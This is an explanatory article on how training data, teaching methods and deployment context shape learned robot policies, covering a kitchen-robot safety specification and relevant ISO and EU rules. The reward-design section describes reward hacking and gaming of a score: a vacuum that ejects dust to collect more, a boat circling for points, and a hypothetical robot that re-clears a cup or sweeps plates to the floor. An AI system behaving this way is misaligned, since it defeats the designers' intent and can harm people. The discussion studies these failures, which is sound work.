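# How training data and deployment context shape robot behaviour, and what that means for safe deployment

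## What determines how a trained robot behaves

A trained robot's movements come from a function learned from examples or trial and error, rather than from rules written by an engineer, as in older machines. Roboticists call this function a policy. It takes in what the robot senses and what people tell it, and outputs the next actions. Robot arms that fold laundry and household robots that tidy kitchens increasingly work this way, as do large parts of the software in self-driving cars.

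A programmed welding arm repeats a path that an engineer specified. Anyone with the code can read the program's branches, such as an instruction to stop if a part is missing. Such machines have run reliably since the early 1960s, largely because, as the robotics company Generalist AI points out, factories tightly control the machines' surroundings. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these fixed-task systems with trained ones, whose builders want them to handle objects and rooms that nobody could list in advance.

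Training makes a robot flexible, but nobody can then read the rules it follows. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy consists of about five billion adjustable numbers, and none of them can be identified as the rule for what to do when a part is missing. To find out what such a robot will do in a given situation, people mostly have to put it there and watch. One attempt at a task, from start to finish, is called a rollout, and much of what people know about trained robots comes from counting successful rollouts.

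### One control cycle

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model: a policy, usually built on a model already trained on images and text, that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Its inputs are up to four camera views (front, both wrists and sometimes the rear), a few earlier frames from each, the positions of the robot's joints, and a prompt. In one example from Ai and colleagues the prompt names the task (peel vegetables) and the current step (pick up the peeler), asks for a certain speed and the top quality score, specifies no mistakes, and states whether the commands will refer to joints or to the hand. It can also include generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

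The model uses these inputs to produce an action chunk, a sequence of 50 commands. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a newer chunk based on newer images. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 commands a second, so they switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Its heavier UR5e industrial arms run at 20 commands a second, so they switch every 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. An ordinary programmed controller turns each command into motor effort, so only part of the robot's control is learned.

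Other systems work in much the same way. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a two-armed robot. These policies take three images and 14 joint values and return 30 joint targets, which cover about one second of movement.

The function returns a full chunk for any input, including a blurred image or a room unlike anything in its training. Detecting a problem is therefore often the job of a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs during operation and signals likely failure or an unfamiliar situation.

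### Teaching method, training data and context

A compact way to write the policy is

π(action | observation, context)

which reads: the probability of each possible action, given the current sensor readings and the context. Context means everything else supplied at run time: instructions, goal images, labels, memory, written rules. Many papers put only the instruction in that place. Ai and colleagues widened it, and their training objective, slightly simplified, is

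maximise over θ the average, over D, of log π_θ(a | o, C)

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D for the dataset, and a, o and C for a recorded action, the accompanying observation and the context. Training adjusts θ to make the recorded actions likely.

The teaching method determines what training maximises. Behaviour cloning maximises resemblance to the actions recorded in demonstrations, which are examples of a task that usually come from a person controlling the robot. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a numerical reward through trial and error. The newsletter Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. They made no progress when they rewarded only complete success. Rewards for partial progress worked after 50 hours of training, but the robot's technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations added,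 the robot learned the same task in about six hours and with better technique.

Training on the data, D, usually happens in stages, with pre-training on many tasks followed by fine-tuning on the task or robot at hand. Researchers can see the data's effect by removing some of it. When Ai and colleagues retrained their model without the episodes that earlier policies had generated during evaluation, it performed worse on every task they compared, including making espresso and folding laundry.

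After training ends, a user can still change a robot's behaviour through its context. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that does a task, such as putting a marker into a cup, when prompted with a recording of a demonstration. The technology site tbreak reports that the recording lasts 3 to 12 seconds and that the model needs no further training. Both accounts rest on the company's own claims.

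These influences can be described separately, but in practice they depend on each other. A request for "quality 5" changes what π0.7 does because people had scored its training episodes from 1 to 5, so the label was already associated with a way of moving. When Ai and colleagues dropped the speed, quality and mistake labels, the policy again got worse across the board. Without labels, a policy tends to average good and clumsy executions of the same task. Similarly, a safety rule that an operator types in may not change the robot's behaviour if training never linked that kind of rule to any behaviour.

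### Training distribution and distribution shift

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. Changing how often training draws on each recording changes this distribution, even if the recordings stay the same. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), for example, pools nine families of public robot data. The large AgiBot-World collection makes up 30.4% of the stored data but 22.9% of the draws in training, while the older Open X-Embodiment collection makes up 3.3% of the stored data but 8.8% of the draws.

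Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. To organise the possibilities, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and change one thing at a time. They ask whether the change affects the image, the instruction or the action that an expert would take, and arrive at 22 kinds of change. For someone putting a robot to work, a coarser grouping is easier to use:

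| What changed | Example | Does the right action change? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Different lighting or table colour | No |
| Objects or layout | Clutter, a higher surface, a heavier object | Usually, and sometimes with no visible sign |
| Robot body or sensors | A new gripper, a camera in a new position | With the gripper, yes; with the camera, the image changes but the required movement need not |
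| Task | "Rotate the bottle" in place of "pick up the bottle" | Yes, and perhaps only the instruction reveals it |
| People nearby | Somebody reaches across the table | Often, within a fraction of a second |

Most of these examples come from Gao and colleagues, though the last row does not. None of their 22 kinds covers a person moving near the robot. In their formal model, the next state of the scene follows from its present state and the robot's action, which leaves little room for someone who acts independently. This simplification is reasonable for comparing policies at a table, but it leaves out much of what matters in a kitchen.

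Changes in mass, friction and fragility call for particular caution because they may not be visible. A full milk carton with its cap on can look exactly like an empty one, so a policy that relies on cameras can't respond to the difference in weight until the robot starts lifting.

A shift makes failure more likely but not certain. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts on the UR5e arms, although the training set contained no laundry folding for those arms, and it matched expert human operators' first tries with that robot. The usual precaution is to state an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, and keep the system within it. This is hard to do for a learned policy because the limits of the training distribution are not written down anywhere.

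### Failing at the task, or doing the wrong one well

A robot told to put a plate in the trash shows a lack of competence if it drops the plate on the way. If it instead carries the plate smoothly to the dish bin, where plates always went during training, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. "Goal" here means only the result that the behaviour reliably produces, and does not imply that the robot wants anything.

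Physical Intelligence deliberately tested π0.7 with instructions that contradicted its training data. In the data, clearing a table meant putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin, and the testers asked for the reverse. Ai and colleagues explain that when a robot has always done the same thing in a given scene, a policy trained on those recordings will often copy the usual behaviour whatever the instruction. The scene has become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but has no causal bearing on the task. In the company's own tests, π0.7 followed the reversed instructions much better than its earlier models did.

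The two failures call for different responses. More gripping practice fixes dropped plates, but it also helps a robot with the wrong goal reach that goal faster. A monitor can detect fumbling by looking for repeated grasps or a stalled arm, but a robot that steadily carries a plate to the wrong bin looks successful to anyone who hasn't read the instruction.

It can be hard to tell whether a robot lacks a skill or is falling back on habit. Physical Intelligence also asked a robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all of its recordings for that task showed food moving the other way. A robot that failed there might have failed for either reason, and the success rate alone would not distinguish the two.

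A robot can pursue a wrong goal even when it isn't repeating a stale habit. Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1 model shakes bags to settle their contents and reaches for falling objects, and acknowledges that such unplanned behaviour can be a liability as well as a strength. For example, reaching for a falling object is helpful over an empty bench but could be dangerous if someone's hand is underneath.

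### Why robot data is scarce

Language models could be trained on text from the internet. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no equivalent stock. Writing leaves a record that a model can be trained on, but people doing physical tasks such as washing up didn't record how their joints moved.

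The most direct substitute is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images, joint states and commands. The data matches the robot's body exactly, but it is expensive because every hour of it ties up a robot and a worker. Encord, a San Francisco company that the Los Angeles Times visited in May 2026, charges up to $1,000 per hour of data. One operator there can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He deletes the attempts in which he spills, so the data under-represents the moments after something has gone wrong.

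Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K in June 2026 and call it the largest open teleoperation dataset. Larger training collections combine data from several robots or use simulated and human data. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) mixes all of these, while Generalist AI and Dyna Robotics (2026) say they pre-train on human activity data and no robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) draws on HumanNet, a very large collection of human video.

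| Collection | What it records | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K (Allshire and colleagues) | Teleoperated two-armed robot, 195 tasks | 3,553 |
| Nine public families (*From Pixels to Actions*) | Many kinds of robot | 9,927 |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | Real robots / simulation / human video | over 8,000 / 11,000 / 53,000 |
| GEN-1 (Generalist AI) | People wearing recording devices | over 500,000 |
| DYNA-2 (Dyna Robotics) | First-person human video | over 1 million |
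| HumanNet (*Open-HumanWAM*) | First- and third-person human video | 1 million |

ABC-130K amounts to 148 days of continuous recording. The roboticist Ken Goldberg put the shortfall in robot training data at 100,000 years in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), and others now quote his figure. According to van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, it is the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Because the figure measures years of reading, not hours of movement, it gives only a rough sense of scale. How much data robots need is disputed, and The Robot Report describes a heated argument over whether to keep collecting data or to program more of the behaviour by conventional engineering.

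Recordings of people can be collected quickly because they need no robot. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites one study that gathered 1,400 human demonstrations an hour, compared with 135 using a robot. The data company Micro1 was receiving over 160,000 hours of chore videos a month from about 4,000 people, according to Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report from spring 2026. The usable amount is smaller than the headline totals, though. *Open-HumanWAM* kept about 40,744 hours from its HumanNet source after selecting first-person footage and curating it.

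*EgoStudy* (2026) explains that human video shows how hands move and how that motion affects objects. The video doesn't include the robot's body, and differences in how people and robots move can limit what carries over even when the hand tracking is accurate. Simulators also reproduce contact and friction poorly. Developers therefore often use co-training, which combines data from the target robot with data from other sources. Because data from the target robot is scarce, training in effect includes a distribution shift between the other sources and that robot. The robot's own data, about an hour per task for GEN-1, has to correct for this shift.

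### Why physical errors are harder to undo

A person can usually reject a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, though there is less opportunity to do so when the language model can delete files. A robot's output is movement, which takes effect before anyone can review it. If π0.7 is executing 25 commands per chunk and a hand enters the scene just after the cameras have supplied their images, the policy cannot respond for half a second on most of the company's robots, or 1.25 seconds on the UR5e, plus the model's computing time.

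A robot's actions leave lasting changes in the world. The coffee operator at Encord has to empty the mug back into the pot by hand before each new attempt, even when the last one went well. Nobody can undo a broken glass or a burned hand. An error also changes what the robot observes next, so after a spill the policy must act in a situation that its training data may scarcely contain. This is one way small mistakes can grow under imitation.

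A safety filter, which changes or blocks commands that would break a stated physical limit, can address part of this risk. For example, it can cap an arm's speed or keep the arm out of a marked area. It won't stop a robot from putting a plate in the wrong bin, because doing so breaks no such limit.

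## Specifying the task, the setting and the hazards

Builders need a written specification before they collect any data, because a safety filter enforces only the limits that someone has stated, and testers cannot count failures until someone has defined success. For a robot with learned behaviour, the specification should cover the task, the operational design domain, the hazards, a tolerable failure rate for each hazard, and what the robot must do when it is outside the domain.

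Such a document affects the robot only through the demonstrations, rewards and instructions that people derive from it, and through any filters and monitors around the learned policy, because nobody can write it into the policy line by line. Much of its content can be lost in the process.

### A specification for a family kitchen

The table outlines a specification for a one-armed, wheeled robot that clears a family's kitchen after meals. The figures are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

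| Part | Entry | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put used dishes, cutlery and cool pans in the dishwasher and food scraps in the bin. Leave everything else where it is. | 1 clearing in 20 unfinished |
| Domain | One kitchen that an installer has checked. Lights on, floor dry, objects under 2 kg and below 45 °C, no child or pet within 1.5 metres of the arm. | – |
| Hazard | The arm hits or traps someone and injures them | 1 in 10 million clearings |
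| Hazard | A knife, broken glass or hot liquid injures someone | 1 in 1 million |
| Hazard | Medicine ends up in the bin or within a child's reach | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazard | A dish breaks without injuring anyone | 1 in 500 |
| Outside the domain | Stop reaching, keep hold of the object or set it down on the nearest clear surface, and alert an adult. Continue only after the adult confirms. | 1 missed exit in 1,000 |

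Rates this small are hard to interpret until they are multiplied by the number of uses. If 10,000 homes run the robot twice a day, it does 7.3 million clearings a year. At the rates in the table, its arm would injure someone slightly less than once a year across all those homes, and knives, glass and hot liquid would injure about seven people a year. Medicine would be misplaced 73 times a year, and each home would lose one or two dishes. People may disagree about whether seven injuries are acceptable, but an estimate lets them debate it before the robots ship. Showing that a robot meets such a rate is a separate and difficult problem.

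The entries also constrain one another. Suppose a child comes within reach of the arm once in every ten clearings, and the robot fails to detect the child one time in 1,000. It will then keep working beside a child once in 10,000 clearings. To stay within one injury in 10 million clearings, no more than one in 1,000 of those encounters may end in injury. A slow, light, padded arm helps to meet that limit even if the policy does not improve.

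A single overall success rate would hide all of this. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes treating safety as a gate, so that a robot is not ready if its safety evidence falls below a set threshold, however well it does the task. High running costs only make a robot less worth having.

### Drawing the boundary of the domain

The robot or a person must be able to check each condition in the domain. An ordinary camera can detect whether the lights are on but can't measure a pan's temperature, so the 45 °C limit needs either a thermal sensor or a household rule, such as waiting half an hour after cooking. An object's weight becomes apparent only when the arm starts to lift it, as with the full milk carton. Conditions also change after installation. For example, a new puppy may put the kitchen outside the domain even though the robot hasn't changed.

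The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving, where it mostly describes external conditions such as weather. Ando widens it for robots into what the paper calls a site envelope, which has three sets of limits, all of which can change over time:

z(t) ∈ E_spatial(t) × E_operational(t) × E_cognitive(t)

Here z(t) is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time t, and it must satisfy all three sets of limits at once. In the kitchen, the spatial limits include the floor plan and the lighting. The operational limits include a working network connection and a dishwasher that isn't already running. The cognitive limits concern what the policy can tell apart. An arm that can easily lift a pill box is still outside its envelope if the policy can't distinguish medicine from sweets.

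Ando wants the robot to notice when it leaves the envelope and then restrict its actions, hand over to a person or move to a minimum-risk condition before anyone gets hurt. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial. The cognitive limits it describes are also the hardest to write down. A builder can list the objects used in testing and treat all others as outside the envelope, but a robot in a family kitchen will encounter unlisted objects within days.

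### What demonstrations, rewards and instructions leave open

People also specify the robot's behaviour when they train and instruct it, often without looking at the document. Suppose the company records its demonstrations in a test kitchen staffed by adults. The document requires the robot to stop when a child reaches across the table, but no recording shows a child. Behaviour cloning then has no example to copy of how to respond to a child, but the policy will still output a movement.

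Demonstrations can also contradict the specification. If operators find it quicker to carry a knife with the blade pointing forward, they will teach the robot that habit in hundreds of recordings, even though the specification lists knife injuries as a hazard.

Reinforcement learning can leave different gaps in the task specification. A robot that earns a point for each object it removes from the table can get the maximum score by sweeping the plates onto the floor. If the designer adds a penalty for breakages, the robot could still throw away the pill box without losing points. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of harm a negative side effect of a misspecified reward, meaning that the designer left something important out of the reward.

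Reward hacking occurs when a robot scores well on the measure used to reward it without doing the task as intended. A textbook example is a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more. In a racing game, a boat controlled by a trained policy went round in circles gathering points instead of finishing the race. The kitchen robot could do much the same by putting a cup back on the table and clearing it again.

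Instructions are incomplete too. Taken literally, "clear the table" includes the homework, the vase and the coffee that somebody is still drinking. Family members know to leave these alone, but a policy has to learn the exceptions from its training data, in which every table may have held only dirty dishes. Spelling out the exceptions may not be enough if the policy repeats what it learned in training despite the instruction. Physical Intelligence tested for this risk with its reversed bins.

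A builder can look for these gaps by checking which recordings, reward terms, instructions or filters express each line of the specification, because a line that none of them expresses has no influence on the robot. The line "Leave everything else where it is", for example, needs recordings in which an operator clears the plates around a phone without moving the phone.

### Treating the reward as evidence

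Such a check finds only the omissions that somebody thinks to look for. To handle the rest, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested inverse reward design, in which the robot treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment and stays uncertain about anything that environment did not contain.

In one example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. After deployment the robot encounters lava. She never considered it, so her reward gives lava no penalty, or an arbitrary value if the terrain detector mistakes it for something else. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. There was no lava in training, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same driving there, and we can't infer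 from Alice's choice of reward whether she minds lava.

The mathematics makes this precise. The value of a route ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the route contains (cells of dirt, grass, lava and so on) and w gives each feature a weight. Alice writes down weights w̃, while her real wishes correspond to unknown weights w*. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour, judged by their real wishes, in the training environment:

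P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes that the robot takes in training when it follows w̃. The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of real wishes:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Because the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every reward. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z, so the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Its estimate of the grass weight improves, however, because Alice's weights affected how much grass the robot crossed.

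The sum in Z takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward requires solving a new planning problem. One approximation treats the reward Alice wrote as the same kind of evidence as a set of demonstrations. It infers her wishes as if she had given β demonstrations of the driving that reward produces in training.

### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty helps only if the robot acts on it. Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. A short route crosses two cells of lava, and a detour around them costs four extra points in travel. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route, as though it had no doubts at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the route with the best worst case:

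ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ]

In the worst case, crossing the lava loses the robot 20 points, so it takes the detour. In their experiments, the researchers assumed the worst case at each step rather than once for the whole route, which is more cautious and worked better with a limited sample. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because shifting every feature by a constant can change which route scores best. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference, so when in doubt the robot tried to match what it would have done there.

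The experiments took place on simulated grid maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps included 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered the lava. When the reward was a simple function of 50 raw measurements of each cell, robots using inverse reward design largely avoided the lava, even without a lava detector. In another test, lava produced readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass's on the other. The robot headed for a target whose readings on the two sensors were consistent.

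Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. A kitchen robot could have the same problem if its perception system labels a pill box as food packaging before the planner considers what to do with it.

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, worst-case planning makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things too, including a giant pot of gold. In a kitchen, it would leave the family's new crockery on the table. The researchers expected that the robot would have to ask the designer follow-up questions, an approach that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops. That work also relaxes the assumption that real wishes take the form of a weighted sum, though it still needs a prior and a workable way to update it.

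A prior can only help if it includes something close to the designer's real wishes. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express "avoid lava". The model of the designer is also simple, and it does not allow for systematic mistakes, which real designers probably make, such as testing only in kitchens without children. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left tests with human designers to future work.

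Inverse reward design also requires an explicit reward and a planner that can use it. A policy trained by behaviour cloning has neither, so the method can't simply be added to π0.7. The reasoning still applies to demonstrations. If no recording shows a pill box, the fact that the operators never avoided one isn't evidence that they would have thrown it away.

### What the standards require

Safety standards provide a list of hazards and a way to grade them, so builders don't have to devise their own. Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary, but customers and regulators often demand compliance.

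| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current edition from 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including household ones | 2014 edition; successor in final draft as of June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft as of June 2026; publication planned for about May 2028 |
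| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, in road vehicles | Current edition from 2022 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

The kitchen robot falls under ISO 13482. As of June 2026, its successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting formal approval. BSI, the British standards body, attributes the revision to the market's growth since 2014 and its division into robot types, each with its own hazards. The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 has clauses on speed control, limits to the robot's operational space, and autonomous decisions and actions. It bases the required performance of safety functions on how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether a person could avoid it. Under the draft, builders should also check whether standard figures, such as the speed at which people's limbs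 approach a machine, suit children and elderly people. The draft deals mainly with human safety, so it leaves the builder to deal with mistakes such as putting cutlery in the bin.

ISO's draft follows the functional safety approach of two older machinery standards, which concern how reliably the safety-related parts of a control system work. The approach suits brakes and switches, whose failure rates engineers can estimate. But a robot can set a knife down beside a toddler even when no part is broken. The error rate of its policy depends on how the kitchen differs from the training data, so a rate measured in one home may not apply in another.

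ISO 21448 deals with this kind of hazard for road vehicles. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when everything works as built but a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation, or when someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios they don't know about. A kitchen robot's builder can use the same method, but if the robot's policy accepts any instruction in any room, the number of unknown dangerous scenarios starts out very large.

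In a factory, the same arm would come under ISO 10218. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), reached its final ballot in October 2024 and was to replace the 2011 edition. Industrial practice relies on someone assessing a particular application, such as welding one type of part in one cell. This assessment is harder when a worker can give the robot a new task by typing a sentence.

Robots that balance raise a more basic problem, because cutting their power makes them fall over. BSI's summary of the proposal for ISO 25785-1 notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such machines, ISO 10218 omits the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries have worked on the new standard since its approval in May 2025. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety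 requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* excludes household use and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, so it won't directly protect a family that buys a walking robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft numbered 25874, is meant to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots.

Software updates make all of these standards harder to apply. Ando points out that a new model, prompt or map can change how a robot behaves and make earlier safety evidence out of date. A company that retrains its policy every month would have to work out each month which earlier test results are still valid.

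### What European law requires

The EU Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and apply directly in every member state, with no transition period. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an outside body must assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and performs a safety function, as well as any machinery with such a system built in. The machine must also stay within defined safety limits however its behaviour evolves.

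These provisions fit robots with learned policies awkwardly. Many policies stop changing when training ends, and a fixed policy is hard to describe as self-evolving, although Gowling WLG reads the rule as covering any machine learning used for a safety function. The focus on safety functions also leaves a gap. On this reading, a learned detector that stops the arm when a child approaches would need outside assessment, but the policy that creates the danger by deciding where to put the knife might not, because its function is clearing the table.

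The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for safety-related AI in machinery, but lawmakers amended it in 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the amendments mean that machinery with AI components need only follow the rules for its own sector, which are supposed to give equivalent protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* disputes that the protection is equivalent, arguing that the Machinery Regulation has nothing to match the AI Act's requirements on data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. This overstates the case on cybersecurity, since Gowling WLG lists new cybersecurity requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The point about data governance is more serious for learned robots, because gaps in the training data, such as the absence of children from kitchen scenes, are a direct source of hazards. The European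 Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the machinery rules.

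## Choosing how to teach the robot

Developers have four main ways to teach a robot the task they have specified: behaviour cloning, correction during the robot's own attempts, reinforcement learning in simulation, and reinforcement learning on a real robot. They often use several in turn. The choice affects what the robot does after it makes a mistake and how many failures people have to put up with while it learns.

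### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats control as a prediction problem. To teach the kitchen robot to move a cup from the table to the dishwasher, a developer would go through these steps:

1. Operators record demonstrations by teleoperating the arm through the task many times.
2. Software splits the recordings into pairs, each with an observation and the action that followed it.
3. Training adjusts the policy until its predicted actions are close to the recorded ones.
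4. The developer picks the version that best predicts some held-out recordings and runs it on the robot.

The method needs people who can do the task by operating the robot, but it doesn't need a reward or simulator. Training is also relatively safe, since a person controls every movement until step 4.

A narrow task may need few recordings. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed robot that cost under $20,000 to build. To record a demonstration, an operator moves a smaller pair of arms, and the robot's joints copy them. From about 50 demonstrations, or ten minutes of recording, the robot learned tasks such as slotting a battery into place and opening a condiment cup. It succeeded 80–90% of the time, although an error of a few millimetres would ruin either task.

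The choice of what to record as "the action" affects what information the training data contains. Zhao and colleagues recorded the positions of the operator's arms rather than the robot's. When the robot's gripper presses against something, the operator's arm moves slightly further than the robot's can, and that gap determines how hard the robot pushes. Recording the robot's positions instead would have lost this information about force.

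A cloned policy tends to move like its demonstrators, with their pace and their bad habits. It typically fails by drifting away from the situations in the recordings. Suppose the operators always lowered the gripper over the centre of the cup, but the policy lowers it a centimetre to the left, clips the rim and knocks the cup over. If no recording shows a cup on its side, the policy has no example to copy, and its next action may make matters worse.

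### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next, so it can drift into situations the demonstrator never encountered. Its error rate there may be far higher than the rate measured on the recorded demonstrations.

Suppose a rollout has T decisions, and ε is the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in situations from the demonstrations. Each step is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake and scores 1 at every remaining step.

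With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the error probabilities over the rollout add up to 0.2. If all of that probability falls on the first step, the robot has a 20% chance of going wrong immediately and incurring a cost of 1 at each of the 200 steps, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 200 = 40. If the probability is spread evenly, the first mistake tends to come later and the expected cost is about 19.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

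J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a rollout, π is the cloned policy and π* is the demonstrator. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible extra cost. Cloning does this badly on some problems, so nobody can prove a better bound without extra assumptions. But 40 is only an upper bound, and a robot that nudges a cup slightly and can still see it may lose only a step or two.

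### Correcting the robot during its own attempts

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the expert's answers in the situations that the robot itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
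4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also control the robot part of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy wastes effort on situations that later policies will never reach.

For a policy with error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

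J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u = 1, the bound in the example is 1 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, compared with 40 for cloning. If recovering from a mistake can add as much as five bad steps, u = 5 and the bound is 1. If a single mistake can ruin the whole rollout, u can be as high as 200 and the bound is 40 again. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on whether the robot can recover from its mistakes, as it usually can after nudging a cup but can't after dropping a glass.

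The figure of 0.2 is also an upper bound, and it is idealised because the full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant and assumes a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. The two values of ε measure errors in different situations, and a policy may well make more errors in the awkward ones it creates for itself than in those from demonstrations.

Step 3 is difficult with a robot arm because a person looking at a photograph of a half-tipped cup can't easily state the right angle for every joint. Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of labelling with a teleoperation system as time-consuming and unnatural. In a common variant, human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail and steers it back, and the recording of the correction becomes training data.

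This variant needs an attentive operator, and an imperfect policy has to move a real arm. The resulting policy tends to behave like a cloned one that has also learned some recoveries. It typically fails by copying weaknesses in the corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π∗0.6* that taking over disrupts the robot's movement, that even experts intervene with uneven quality, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as overall speed. A careful operator also takes over before the knife slips, so the data may not show what to do after it slips.

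Noise injection may provide some of the same benefit without repeated sessions. It adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands during recording. The robot carries out the disturbed commands, but the dataset keeps the original ones for it to learn from. The expert has to keep correcting the robot's course, so the recordings include those corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent runaway errors if the physics is smooth, the expert can recover from small disturbances, and some of the recordings contain no noise. In the paper's simulated running task, large enough disturbances worked about as well as more elaborate interactive methods.

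Zhao and colleagues warn that in delicate work the disturbance may make the demonstration fail. Shaking an arm that is holding a knife would also be reckless.

### When longer tasks are no harder to clone

The T²ε bound led many researchers to think that cloning was fundamentally worse than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap can disappear. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by −log p when it gives probability p to the demonstrator's action.

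Consider a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a set Π of candidate policies that includes a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Each candidate applies a single rule at every step, as a neural network does when the same weights control the whole rollout. Training can then discard any candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. After n demonstrations, the chance that the surviving policy disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in a new rollout is at most about

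log|Π| / n

This expression doesn't depend on the length of the task. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance is about 1.4%, whether the task takes 200 steps or 2,000. If every step carries its own reward, a disagreement can still lose more reward in a longer task, so the possible loss grows in proportion to the length, but no longer with its square. If the total reward is capped, for example at one point for a finished task, the loss doesn't grow with length at all.

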